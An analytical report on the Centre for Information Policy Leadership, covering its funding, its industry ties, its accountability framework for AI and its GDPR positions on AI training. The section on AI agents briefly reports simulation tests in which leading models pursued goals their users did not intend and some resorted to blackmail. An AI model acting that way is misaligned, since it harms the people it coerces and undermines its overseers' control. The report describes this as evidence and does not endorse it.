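# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership and its accountable AI framework

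## What is CIPL, who pays for it, and how independent is it?

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank that works on privacy law, data policy and the governance of artificial intelligence. The American law firm Hunton & Williams (now Hunton) and a group of companies founded it in 2001. Its staff publish white papers, answer government consultations and arrange meetings between corporate privacy officers and regulators. CIPL has promoted organisational accountability more than any other idea. This means that an organisation should put effective internal measures in place to meet its obligations and be able to show that it has done so. CIPL developed the idea for privacy and now recommends it for AI.

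Much of this work concerns European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the EU's main privacy law. Independent public bodies called data protection authorities enforce privacy law in each country; the British one is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier uses.

Most of the companies that fund CIPL have to obey one or more of these laws. This is publicly known, and it doesn't make CIPL's papers wrong, but anyone deciding how much weight to give them needs to know how CIPL's funding, staff and access to regulators are connected.

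### Founding and leadership

CIPL's *Who We Are* lists offices in Washington, Brussels and London. CIPL is closely tied to its parent law firm. In a footnote to its response on the draft AI Act, CIPL (2021) called itself a think tank "in the law firm of Hunton Andrews Kurth LLP", the firm's name at the time. Its president works from the firm's London address, and the firm's press staff handle its announcements. The firm's global privacy and cybersecurity practice advises companies on the laws that CIPL comments on.

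Martin Abrams co-founded CIPL and ran it for 13 years. He came from the credit-reporting company Experian, where he had been vice president of information policy, according to his speaker biography, Privacy Conference 2018's *Martin Abrams*. Hunton & Williams announced in *Accenture's Global Director of Data Privacy Bojana Bellamy To Assume Presidency* (2013) that Abrams would retire on 1 September 2013 and stay on as an adviser, and that Bellamy would succeed him the next day.

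Abrams came out of retirement to become the first executive director of the Information Accountability Foundation (IAF), a non-profit that dates from 2013. Pfeifle's *Cullen Joins Information Accountability Foundation as Executive Strategist* describes it as an independent centre for the Global Accountability Project, the series of international talks on accountability that Abrams had led and that began with the Galway Project. So the foundation took the project, and CIPL kept the member companies and the tie to the law firm. But CIPL also went on working on accountability. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Celebrates Two Decades of Data Policy Innovation*, which marked the think tank's twentieth birthday, named accountability as perhaps what CIPL was best known for.

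Abrams explained the need for the new foundation in IAPP's *Abrams To Lead Information Accountability Foundation*, saying that the leading organisation in the field "must be a non-profit open to all stakeholders" if people are to trust it. He did not mention CIPL, but CIPL sits inside a law firm and sells membership to companies. The foundation was also close to industry. Its chairman at the time, Peter Cullen, was a general manager at Microsoft, and he said that the project's funders had decided to incorporate it.

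Bellamy came from corporate privacy work. She was global director of data privacy at the consultancy Accenture for 12 years, and before that spent eight years as a consultant at Privacy Laws & Business, which ran audits and projects for public and private clients in Britain and abroad. At Accenture she built a compliance programme covering more than 50 countries or territories and won European regulators' approval for binding corporate rules, the internal rules under which a multinational may move personal data out of the EU. She also chaired the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the main professional body in the field, in 2011 and 2012. CIPL's *Meet Bojana Bellamy* lists her current seats on outside bodies, including an advisory board at Mercedes-Benz, a UK government expert council on international data flows and a reference panel of the Global Privacy Assembly,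 the worldwide forum of data protection authorities.

CIPL has also drawn on people with standing outside business. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, served for years as its senior policy adviser and argued in his own writing that privacy notices and consent forms protect people poorly. That criticism supports the case for accountability, which shifts some of the burden from the person clicking "agree" to the organisation. Richard Thomas ran the ICO as UK Information Commissioner from 2002 to 2009 and then joined CIPL, bringing a regulator's view of what companies can reasonably be asked to prove. CIPL's *A Year in Review* (2025) still listed him as global strategy adviser.

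### Members and money

CIPL says on its membership page that its members fund its work and the law firm subsidises it. The page lists about 80 members, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, TikTok, Salesforce and SAP. Some members deal in personal data, such as Acxiom, LiveRamp, ZoomInfo and Dun & Bradstreet. The list extends beyond technology and data companies to banks (JP Morgan Chase, BNP Paribas), drug companies (AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson), and Coca-Cola, Nike and Disney. It does not include Anthropic or any civil liberties group. The closest member to a consumer body is BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for business.

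CIPL reported 80 member companies in July 2021 and "85+" in July 2025. It gives the number as "75+" on the page with the membership list and "70+" on a newer page. CIPL sometimes counts project supporters together with members, so the differences may be due as much to how it counts as to companies leaving.

Companies can join CIPL at several levels, which it has listed as Advisory, Premier, Regional and SME (small and medium-sized enterprises). CIPL's *Tailored Membership for Meaningful Impact* has a Basic level instead of Premier, and also includes the option to join a single project on AI, children's privacy, cybersecurity or the simplification of EU digital law. The level affects how much influence a company has. CIPL offers Advisory members a "central role" in shaping its policy agenda and the chance to "co-create" white papers and policy recommendations. Regional members contribute to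 submissions in their own region (the US or Europe). SME members get practical tools, access to experts and a chance to have the small-company view heard.

CIPL does not publish its fees for any membership level. Its membership pages and its 2025 review also give no budget and no figure for the firm's subsidy. This is the largest gap in its disclosure, because an outsider cannot tell whether CIPL's funding is closer to 80 equal contributions or to five contributors supplying half its income, in which case it could not risk annoying any of the five. CIPL also consults for public and private clients, presumably for a fee.

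### Access to regulators

Much of what members buy is time with officials. Member benefits include roundtables, retreats and delegation visits with regulators around the world, and at the Advisory level "closed-door discussions" with regulators and policymakers. CIPL's newer membership page describes the whole package as "a direct pathway to influence global data policy". In its 2025 review, CIPL tells members that its events let them engage closely with key policymakers and gain early insight.

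In 2025, CIPL staff spoke on more than 40 panels and keynote stages. They published a dozen papers that CIPL counts as key, on subjects from AI agents to regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes in which a company tests a product with a regulator's guidance). They also answered consultations from India, Brazil, Canada, Australia, the EU's board of data protection authorities and the US states of Colorado and New Jersey. CIPL held a members' summit in Washington and a European one in Amsterdam, and regulators or other officials spoke at both. It also ran two full-day sessions for senior professionals, in New York and Santa Monica, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it.

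CIPL's advocacy can draw on what officials say at such meetings. *The GDPR's First Six Years* (2024), which CIPL timed for the European Commission's review of the law, draws on CIPL's own research, a survey of its members, and discussions with industry experts, regulators and academics at an executive retreat in Madrid that March. The report is well informed about how companies experience the GDPR, but it is weaker evidence of how the law works for the people whose data the companies hold, because the survey did not include them.

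People also move between the two sides. In July 2025, CIPL announced that it had hired Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, who had not yet left the regulator (*Centre for Information Policy Leadership Announces Agreement with Stephen Almond to Join*, 2025). Almond had played a leading part in the ICO's work on digital regulation and had sponsored the forum through which British regulators coordinate on it. He was to start in September as vice president of policy and consulting, and to lead CIPL's consulting for public and private clients. Such moves are common in this field, and there is no sign of anything improper in this one, but it means that a member company can now get advice from someone who recently helped to run the regulator.

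Governments also seek CIPL's advice. When the UK's digital ministry consulted on reforming data protection law in 2021, it and CIPL organised two industry roundtables to get feedback on the proposals, and CIPL then included its members' views in its own response, Hunton Andrews Kurth reported. The government later chose Bellamy and a CIPL adviser, Vivienne Artz, for its expert council on international data transfers, according to General Counsel News' *CIPL President Bojana Bellamy and Vivienne Artz OBE, Advisor to CIPL*.

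There is a decent case for this arrangement. A regulator drafting guidance on training data, for example, seldom sees how a compliance department will apply it, and a company is unlikely to describe its difficulties in a public hearing where a rival or an enforcement lawyer may be listening. A closed session with 20 companies gets the regulator candid information quickly, and companies that learn early what the regulator expects can comply sooner. The British ministry evidently thought the exchange worth its time. But regulators have said little publicly about what they gain. The attributed testimonials on CIPL's membership page come from company privacy officers. Almond praised CIPL for "serious, solutions-focused dialogue", but he did so in the announcement of his new job there.

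The harder problem is that civil society seems to have been missing from at least one of CIPL's discussions. CIPL says that it connects business with officials, academics and consumer advocates, and it promises civil society a place in its project on simplifying EU law. Yet CIPL (2026) named industry, data protection authorities, policymakers and academia as the participants in its November 2025 Brussels roundtable on that subject. The roundtable's takeaways include a call for an "urgent shift" to smarter regulation. CIPL distinguishes this from deregulation, but a privacy campaigner might have disputed that distinction.

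### Influence and independence

In 2021 the news organisation POLITICO put Bellamy among the "rulemakers" on its list of 28 people shaping technology in Europe and beyond. It cited her access to the regulators who enforce the GDPR, and noted that CIPL's members included Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon as well as the Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent (neither of which is on the current list). The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth reported this as good news in *Centre for Information Policy Leadership President Bojana Bellamy Named to POLITICO's Tech* (2021). It is good news for a paying member, but Bellamy's access to regulators and CIPL's corporate membership are also what people worried about corporate influence object to.

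The most direct published criticism of CIPL came from the American news site The Intercept (2019), in an article on think tanks that take technology companies' money and advise Congress on privacy. California had passed a strong consumer privacy law the year before. CIPL, which had funding from Amazon, Google and Facebook, urged Congress to pass a federal law that would override the "patchwork" of state laws, and favoured leaving enforcement largely to the Federal Trade Commission, which the article calls toothless. NetChoice, an industry lobby group, wanted much the same. Four advocacy groups that take no corporate money, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Public Citizen, signed a letter opposing any such override. Jeff Chester, who led one of the four, called corporate gifts to privacy think tanks "basically lobbying dollars".

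Markus Heyder, then a vice president of CIPL, replied that its mission "is not to advocate specific industry positions" but to develop globally consistent policies that protect consumers and allow reasonable data use. The article shows that CIPL's position matched its funders' interest, but not that the funding produced it, and there are respectable reasons to favour a single national law. But Heyder's answer fits poorly with the "direct pathway to influence" that CIPL now advertises to prospective member companies.

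CIPL fares better against the charge of secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) complained that technology companies and Brussels think tanks hide their ties, so that companies' interests seem to have independent support. It named several think tanks, but not CIPL. CIPL publishes its members' names, and some members also disclose the tie in the EU Transparency Register, the public database in which organisations that try to influence EU policy state whose interests they represent and what they spend. The German campaign group LobbyControl used the register to compile the affiliations of 20 top companies in its *lobby network top 20*, where CIPL appears under two spellings. The list's 236 entries include universities' research centres and professional bodies, so being listed shows only that a company has declared a tie.

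In *Legal Lobbying*, Korkea-aho (2021) studied law firms that try to influence EU legislation for clients. She found them reluctant to join the EU's lobbying register, and they were the largest group missing from it. Many cite professional secrecy. The register's rules also exempt legal advice without defining it, so it is unclear whether a lawyer who helps a client answer a public consultation is advising or lobbying. Korkea-aho counts drafting such a response as lobbying. Her article makes no finding about CIPL, which answers consultations in its own name rather than for a hidden client, but it gives a reason to ask whether a think tank inside a law firm is lobbying.

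In its 2021 response on the draft AI Act, CIPL wrote that nothing in the submission represents the views of any individual member company or of the law firm. This is very likely true, since dozens of companies from banking to social media will not agree on every line. But a paper can serve an interest that most members share without stating the view of any one of them. In a small example from the same submission, CIPL argued for outcome-based rules, which state the result to be reached and leave the method to the organisation. As evidence it cited Open Loop, a project in which ten AI start-ups carried out impact assessments on their own products. CIPL reported that all ten got better at identifying risks. Open Loop was a Facebook programme, and Facebook was a member of CIPL. CIPL's footnote states neither fact, and only the web address behind the link shows where the project came from.

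## What does the accountability framework ask of an organisation that uses AI?

An organisation that follows the CIPL Accountability Framework has to do seven things: put senior people in charge, assess risks, write down its rules, explain what it is doing, train its staff, check that the rules work, and deal with complaints and failures. CIPL has promoted this list for AI since 2018, and few compliance officers would object to anything on it. Deciding who checks that an organisation has done these things is harder, and CIPL asks for less on that point now than it did in 2009.

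### From a sentence to a legal duty

The idea of accountability in privacy protection is older than CIPL. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published privacy guidelines under which a data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) "should be accountable for complying with measures which give effect to" the other principles. The guidelines left open what this involved. Hunton, in *Centre Releases Galway Accountability Paper*, said little work on the question had followed. This slightly understated what had been done. Canada had made accountability the first principle of its private-sector privacy law, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum had put it in its privacy framework, and European regulators were approving binding corporate rules, which rest on the same idea.

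CIPL's main contribution came in 2009 with the Galway Project, whose meetings were hosted by the Irish data protection commissioner. A small group met in January and a larger one in April. The 40 listed participants included officials from Ireland, Spain, France, Italy, Britain, Canada and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Staff of Microsoft, Google, Intel and Acxiom also took part, as did Bojana Bellamy, then at Accenture, and one person from the campaign group Privacy International. CIPL noted that taking part did not imply endorsement.

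In the resulting paper, CIPL's *Data Protection Accountability* (2009), an accountable organisation had five essential elements:

1. a commitment to accountability, and internal policies that match outside criteria such as the law
2. tools and training to put the policies into effect
3. internal oversight and external verification
4. transparency, and ways for individuals to take part, for example by seeing and correcting their data
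5. remedies for people it harms, and external enforcement

The following year, the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, proposed making accountability a legal duty. Its *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010) drafted an article requiring controllers to take appropriate and effective measures to comply with the law, and to demonstrate this to the regulator on request. It suggested typical measures, including written policies, staff training, complaints handling, privacy impact assessments and audits. These look a lot like the Galway list, and five of the national authorities had sent people to Galway. But the Working Party mentioned CIPL only in a footnote, and it argued that existing EU law already implied most of these duties.

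Both parts went into the GDPR. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for being able to demonstrate it. Article 24 requires technical and organisational measures that suit the processing and the risks it poses to people. CIPL deserves some credit for turning this duty, which it didn't invent, from a vague principle into something that companies can build and regulators can inspect.

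The GDPR also requires more effort where the risk is higher. The Galway paper had already called for protection in proportion to the risks to individuals, and CIPL took this further in 2013 and 2014. The 2013 phase of its accountability work focused on risk, according to CIPL's *Organizational Accountability*, and a separate project in 2014 dealt with privacy risk. The Working Party pointed out that even a small organisation may need rigorous safeguards if it handles health data, while a company compiling a staff directory can show compliance easily.

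By 2019 the five elements had become seven. CIPL (2019) listed them as follows: leadership and oversight; risk assessment; policies and procedures; transparency; staff training and awareness; monitoring and verification; and response and enforcement. Risk assessment now had its own heading, while external verification, individual participation and external enforcement no longer did. Those three remained in the detailed requirements, but in a weaker form. For example, a table from CIPL's *The Case for Accountability* (2018), reproduced by the City of San José, calls for regular self-assessments and internal audits, but for external audit or certification only "in some instances".

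### The seven elements and a hiring tool

CIPL's *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024) contains 37 case studies of organisations applying the elements to AI. In one, a human resources team uses an AI tool to filter CVs. The team carries out the initial risk assessment, audits the results, and has people check whether the tool picks the CVs that a human team would have chosen. The case study does not describe the other steps in the framework.

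Leadership and oversight means that named people, up to board level, are accountable for AI, and that staff can escalate difficult cases. Companies differ on who should lead. One digital communications company chose an engineer to lead its AI committee, while an IT company gave its privacy team responsibility for its ethics board. Many use the "three lines of defence" model, in which the team that uses a system manages its risks, a central governance team supervises, and internal audit checks both. In CIPL's example, the HR team is the first line. The company might also make a senior executive answerable to the board for the tool, and let its AI committee overrule that executive.

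Risk assessment determines how much the company has to do under the other headings. The company assesses each use of AI rather than the technology itself, so the same language model could be a small risk when it tidies meeting notes and a large one when it ranks job applicants. The company places each possible harm on a grid of likelihood and severity, after allowing for safeguards. If the risk is still high, the case goes to an ethics body, which can approve, suspend or stop the project.

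The HR team in CIPL's case has to judge whether the tool is safe and suitable for recruitment. Suppose the team found that the tool marked down people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. Missing out on a job that way is serious, and with thousands of applicants it would happen often, so the company would need to fix the tool and assess it again. CIPL also wants companies to weigh risks against benefits. That is reasonable, but here the company does the weighing and gets most of the benefit, while the applicants bear most of the risk.

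Organisations then put these decisions into written policies and procedures. Companies in the study had rules, for instance, on testing models before release and on the terms suppliers must accept. Almost all of them had trouble agreeing on what counted as AI. The definition matters because if a company classes its CV filter as ordinary office software, none of its AI policies will apply to it. A policy for the filter could let it rank applicants but not reject them, and require a new assessment before anyone used it for a different kind of job.

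Applicants, business customers and regulators need different information, and the transparency element allows for that. A job advertisement could state that software screens CVs, and the employer could tell rejected applicants what counted against them. The supplier might give the employer a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. Regulators would want the risk assessment and the test results, but most companies in the study gave them such information only when asked.

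Training and awareness covers general courses for all staff and specific ones for those who build or use AI. One organisation made bonuses, pay rises and promotions depend partly on completing its ethics training. Recruiters could practise on CVs that the tool had misjudged, since people who have never seen a system fail tend to trust its ranking.

CIPL's case is most informative, but also weakest, on monitoring and verification. Comparing the tool's choices with a human team's would catch a tool that had gone badly wrong, but not a prejudice that the recruiters share. If they have favoured graduates of the same three universities for years, a tool that also favours them will pass the test. The company would learn more by comparing success rates across groups of applicants and reading a sample of the rejected CVs. The team is also auditing a tool that it relies on every day. The other two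 lines of defence exist to deal with this problem, but CIPL does not describe what they did about the tool. Outside certification may become an option. BBB National Programs, which took part in the study, published principles for AI in hiring in 2023, along with a baseline for independent certification.

Response and enforcement covers what happens when something goes wrong. If a rejected applicant complained, a human ("not a bot", CIPL specifies) would reread the CV and could reverse the decision. The company would also find and reconsider any other applicants affected by the same fault. CIPL has the least to offer on this part of the framework. Its appendix lists 80 practices, of which 19 come under policies and procedures and only three under response and enforcement. This may be because most of the organisations had not yet had to answer a regulator's questions about their AI.

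### What the 2024 study can show

CIPL chose 20 organisations that it judged to have shown a commitment to accountable and ethical AI. It interviewed each one separately, read public documents and others they supplied, and sorted their practices under the seven elements. It had done much the same for privacy in 2020, with 17 organisations (including two small or medium-sized businesses and a university) and 46 case studies.

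Most of the organisations in the 2024 study were adapting their existing compliance programmes for AI, and many saw the privacy team as the natural place to start. They tended to set standards centrally and leave business units some freedom in applying them. One company built a chatbot that takes employees through 11 questions about a proposed use of AI and then suggests what to do about the risks. A drug company lets its staff try risky generative AI tools in an internal sandbox without a formal risk assessment, provided the work doesn't affect patients or other outsiders.

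The best example concerns virtual backgrounds for video calls. Early research showed that an AI feature worked badly for some hair textures and styles, especially under certain lighting. The company held the feature back and retrained the model on more representative data. Few of the other cases include the fault, the people it would have affected and what the company did about it, as this one does.

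The study is useful to a compliance department looking for ideas, but it is weak evidence that the framework protects people. CIPL's first stated objective was to show that accountability-based frameworks are "demonstrable, enforceable, and effective", so it had its conclusion before it conducted the interviews. It picked organisations it thought were doing well, had no comparison group of companies without accountability programmes, and did not measure how much harm the programmes had prevented. CIPL itself reports little agreement on how to measure whether such programmes work.

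Most of the case studies are anonymous, which probably made the companies more candid but means that outsiders can't ask the HR team how often its audits found a problem. CIPL names 18 of the participants, and 15 of them (all but IBM, Onfido and PayPal) were on its list of members and project participants in March 2026. The list doesn't separate the two groups, so some of the 15 may not be paying members. Still, the study is largely an account by companies close to CIPL of how well they follow CIPL's advice, so it is unsurprising that they report finding the framework useful.

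Most of the organisations in the study chose to start with an internal ethics board. They said that employees know the business and can talk frankly without exposing trade secrets to outsiders, and that an internal board gives the organisation greater control. Some had set up external boards or were considering them, typically to give advice.

An internal board is compatible with what CIPL asked for in 2009, as long as someone independent checks the whole programme. The Galway paper allowed internal auditors to do this only if they reported to an entity independent of the organisation being audited. Nearly all the organisations in the 2024 report use internal audit, and CIPL no longer attaches that condition. CIPL treated external verification as part of accountability in 2009, whereas in 2024 it notes that external audits may one day become compulsory.

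### What changes with AI agents

In November 2025 CIPL applied the framework to AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks without constant human direction. CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025) keeps the seven elements and adds more specific controls. People set and test an agent's limits before deployment, step in on high-risk decisions while it runs, and keep monitoring its behaviour afterwards. Each agent has its own digital identity, so the organisation can trace its actions, and a "kill switch" can stop it at once. CIPL also divides the work between developers, who test the system and explain its limits, and deployers, who control what data the agent can access and how the business uses the agent.

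These are sensible additions. If an agent searched for candidates, ranked them and wrote to the unsuccessful ones, the company would need a log to find out which step had gone wrong, and a way to stop the letters. But CIPL is inconsistent about how far anyone can trust agents. In its discussion of security, it says that individual agents, unlike humans, will consistently apply the rules they are given and behave predictably. On the next page it gives good reason to doubt this, citing tests in which 16 leading models pursued their goals in ways their users did not intend, and some resorted to blackmail in simulations.

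The evidence has also become more like marketing. CIPL thanks HCLTech, Salesforce and Workday for their support and contributions. All three are on its list of members and participants, and nine of the paper's 16 case studies are about their products or practices. According to one, an HCLTech platform speeds up software testing by 35 to 50%, which has little to do with accountability.

### Is it self-regulation?

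Critics of accountability worry that companies will end up supervising themselves. At the time of the Galway Project, consumer advocates also worried that individuals would have less say over the use of their own data. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how American employers responded to civil rights law with anti-discrimination policies and complaints procedures, which judges came to accept as signs of compliance without looking hard at whether they worked. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has argued that much the same is happening in privacy law, where policies, assessments and privacy officers can take the place of real protection. A company could tick off all seven elements for its CV filter and still reject good candidates because of their sex or race.

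In its 2019 paper, CIPL says accountability adds to an organisation's legal duties without replacing any of them, and so is "not self-regulation". Where the law requires accountability, a company that can't show that it has an accountability programme is in breach even if nothing else has gone wrong. CIPL also points to the FTC, whose settlements with companies can require a full privacy programme and regular audits.

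This is a good answer where there is such a law and a regulator willing to use it. Under the GDPR, an authority investigating the CV filter could demand evidence of the company's safeguards and act if the company had none to show. The answer is poor when a company adopts the framework for AI voluntarily. CIPL says that most privacy regulators expect to see a programme anyway and will look for one in an investigation, but this expectation is weaker than a legal duty.

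Even under the GDPR, a regulator can check that a company has a risk assessment much more easily than it can check whether the assessment is right. The Working Party warned in 2010 that a controller could put measures in place, verify them and still break the law. It accepted that authorities could take such measures into account when setting penalties. CIPL wants them to do so, and argues that accountability will also let regulators with limited resources be more selective about whom they pursue. But if regulators are to treat companies with good programmes more leniently, they need a way to distinguish those programmes from ones that are only well documented. For the CV filter, someone outside the company would have to test it on real applications.

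## How does CIPL say privacy law should apply to AI?

Since 2018, CIPL has worked on whether privacy law allows a company to use personal data for AI, a question its accountability framework doesn't settle. CIPL wants to keep the main principles of data protection law but have regulators interpret them flexibly for AI, especially while a model is being trained. In return, companies would provide safeguards.

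### Where AI and privacy law conflict

Most privacy laws assume that an organisation knows why it wants personal data before it collects any. The organisation has to state its purpose, take only the data that the purpose requires, delete the data afterwards and tell people what it is doing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Tension* (2018), CIPL argued that AI developers have trouble meeting each of these requirements. Their systems find unexpected correlations, so developers can't always name the purpose in advance or tell which data will matter. Asking people for consent to each new use could slow or block useful work. Developers also can't easily tell people how a neural network reached its answer if they don't understand it themselves.

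CIPL's best argument was that deleting race and sex from training data doesn't remove bias, because other features correlate with them. Deleting them also makes the bias harder to find. CIPL cited Microsoft research on pneumonia in which patients with a history of asthma seemed less likely to die, probably because they sought treatment earlier. The researchers could spot this misleading pattern because they had left variables like asthma history in the model.

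CIPL was less careful when it generalised about AI's need for data. "Data is the oxygen of AI," it wrote, and there is almost never enough. Yet the same report mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a Google system that taught itself to play Go with very little training data. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of technical work on data minimisation, carefully using less data can often improve a model's performance and lower its costs. Demand for training data is still high, though. Jennifer King, a privacy fellow at Stanford, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) that everything ever written in English isn't enough.

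### The remedies of 2020

CIPL's *Hard Issues and Practical Solutions* (2020) offered remedies for four principles: fairness, transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation.

Fairness has no settled legal meaning. A university could use the same data on prospective students to reach those whose parents never went to university or to pick out those most able to pay, and most people would judge the two uses differently. CIPL proposed judging fairness by the harm a use might cause rather than by what a reasonable person would expect. It also recommended technical checks, such as changing an applicant's recorded sex to see whether the system's answer changes. This simple check would miss bias that works through other features, the problem CIPL had described in 2018.

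On transparency, CIPL wanted explanations to depend on the audience, as in its framework, and also on how much a decision matters and how visible the processing is. For example, if a face scanner turns a traveller away at the gate, the traveller mostly needs a quick way to contest the result. Some evidence supports this approach. When the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute consulted citizens' juries, people cared more about accuracy than explanation in healthcare, but expected more explanation in recruitment and criminal justice.

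CIPL's proposal on purpose limitation had the largest consequences. The GDPR lets an organisation reuse personal data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. CIPL suggested treating the training of an algorithm as a separate, compatible purpose. It argued that nobody makes decisions about individuals during training, so the risk to them is "lessened or eliminated entirely". CIPL applied the same reasoning to data minimisation, and asked regulators to be less strict about data used in training than about data used by a finished system.

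That was plausible for a fraud detector but is much less so for a language model, which can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to a stranger. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common positions, lists this danger in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It adds that models may infer new facts about people from what they have learned.

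CIPL took up generative AI in December 2024 with *Applying Data Protection Principles to Generative AI* (CIPL, 2024), which added individual rights and cross-border data transfers to the four subjects it had covered earlier. A year later, CIPL still wanted regulators to treat training a foundation model as a separate purpose, and now also said that developers should define and justify that purpose, including the types of personal data they use. The distinction had mainly helped companies reuse data in 2020, but by 2025 CIPL was also presenting it as protection against reuse that people had not been told about.

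### What "necessary" means when more data helps

Under the GDPR, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. CIPL (2025) argues in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* that this does not cap the volume of data, so a huge data set can be lawful if the purpose requires all of it. Even one item of personal data can be too much if it serves no purpose. CIPL considers processing necessary, and not merely useful, when it is essential to a specific, legitimate objective that the developer could not achieve equally well with less data.

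CIPL turns this into a five-step test. The developer should:

1. define the purpose, and how to measure success (accuracy or fairness, for example)
2. consider less intrusive methods, and explain why they fall short
3. find out how much worse the results get with less data, and whether more data still brings proportionate gains
4. keep the data only as long as the purpose requires
5. name the people responsible, and review the decision as the model changes

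Extra data is necessary as long as it improves a model proportionately, and stops being necessary when the gains level off. This is a sensible test, and a developer could do much of it with little computing power by training small models on samples of different sizes. CIPL also gives the example of a drug company that asked for too much data. It wanted the records of every active patient at the medical centres in its research project, most of whom did not have prostate cancer, and the CNIL, the French data protection authority, turned it down.

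This is hard to enforce because the developer chooses the objective. If it wants to build the most capable general-purpose model it can, almost any text helps a little, and adding more may keep helping for a long time. CIPL makes enforcement harder by accepting that some uses of such a model become apparent only as it matures. Its standard is also inconsistent. The same diagram limits processing to what is essential and permits additional data wherever the benefit outweighs the risk to individuals, so a developer could easily meet the second standard while failing the first.

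Regulators agree with part of this. CIPL reports that the CNIL accepts large data sets, and that the authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein consider them essential where they help correct harmful bias. But in the same table of regulators' views, the ICO warns against processing data just because it might be useful later, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, points out that more data doesn't automatically make AI work better.

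Campaigners want data minimisation enforced more strictly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says in *Data Minimization* that broad principles like the GDPR's have been "woefully underenforced". It sees data rules as a possible way to restrain some of the most worrying AI systems, and even the business model behind them. Its disagreement with CIPL is therefore about more than wording. If minimisation stops a company from building a model, AI Now may think the rule is working as it should, while CIPL would ask what society had lost.

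### Technical safeguards and sensitive data

Privacy-enhancing technologies let an organisation use data while exposing less about individuals. In a 2025 paper on the use of these technologies in AI, CIPL presents them as a way to reconcile innovation with privacy.

The clearest example in CIPL's recent work is cancer detection. Accurate detection models need pathology images from many hospitals, which can't freely share them. With federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The images never leave the hospitals. Because the parameter changes can still reveal something about the patients, the hospitals also use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that protects data during computation. CIPL's *Legitimate Interests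 for Data in AI Training* (2025) credits the example to Duality Technologies, which sells such systems, and gives no figures for the resulting model's accuracy or cost.

Differential privacy adds random noise. In its standard form, including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the results less accurate. CIPL acknowledges such trade-offs. It says privacy-enhancing technologies suit some uses and not others, and that a company that applies them badly can degrade its model or fail to hide people's identities. The CNIL has also pointed to the computing demands and immaturity of some of them. Federated learning suits a group of hospitals better than the open web, where the pages are already public and their owners haven't agreed to take part in training.

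The GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, unless a listed exception applies. CIPL would prefer an approach based on context and risk. It gives the example of a therapy chatbot, whose developer may need to train it on people's accounts of suicidal thoughts so that it recognises them. CIPL acknowledges that a company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process such data, and that the exceptions don't give enough room for using it solely to reduce bias. It therefore suggests that the law may have to change, which goes further than asking regulators to interpret it flexibly.

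### The legitimate interests test, applied to public web pages

The GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for every use of personal data. For AI training, CIPL usually favours legitimate interests, which does not require consent. Its December 2025 paper, based on discussions among data protection officers from leading companies, sets out the three parts of the legitimate interests test: purpose, necessity and balancing. A start-up relying on this ground to train a chatbot on several billion public web pages, including news sites, blogs and old discussion forums, would need to meet all three.

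**Purpose.** The start-up's interest must be specific, real and lawful, and it can be commercial. "Advancing AI" would be too vague, but developing a conversational agent to assist users would qualify, an example CIPL takes from the EDPB. The start-up should also record the benefits it expects, such as better answers in languages that most chatbots handle badly, along with supporting evidence. Most developers would pass this part.

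To pass the necessity test, the start-up has to show that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same result. A chatbot clearly needs a great deal of real writing, and CIPL doubts that synthetic or anonymised text has enough variety. But the chatbot needs the names and telephone numbers in that writing much less. In one of CIPL's examples, a manufacturer trained a model to predict late deliveries. It might fail the test because the training data included the names of suppliers' employees, when anonymous identifiers would have been enough. By the same logic, the start-up should filter out contact details and avoid sites that consist largely of personal profiles. The EDPB draft suggests similar measures, and also suggests that developers consider leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping.

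CIPL notes that the EU's Court of Justice is moving towards a stricter reading, under which the processing must be indispensable. CIPL thinks this may be unworkable for AI, because a developer may not know which method is less intrusive until it has tried them. That is a fair point about research, but it doesn't justify scraping first and checking later. As Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) observes, the EDPB accepts that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, so the start-up should experiment on a small sample before it collects the rest.

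In the balancing step, the start-up has to weigh its interest against the effect on the people in the pages. A woman who wrote about her divorce on a forum in 2011, for example, has no relationship with the start-up and had no reason to expect her post to be used to train AI. CIPL argues that people's expectations change as AI becomes familiar. That may be true of something posted this year, but CIPL accepts that older data may need stronger protection. It recommends filtering the data, checking where it came from, and being open about sources. It also wants the start-up to record what society would lose if the training didn't go ahead.

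The start-up can't write to everyone whose name appears in its data. The GDPR waives individual notice where it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and CIPL wants developers to publish a general notice instead. The EDPB accepts that the exception may apply to scraping, but says companies should not routinely rely on it unless they are processing data for archiving, research or statistics. Regulators have reason to be wary, since the ICO reported a "serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024).

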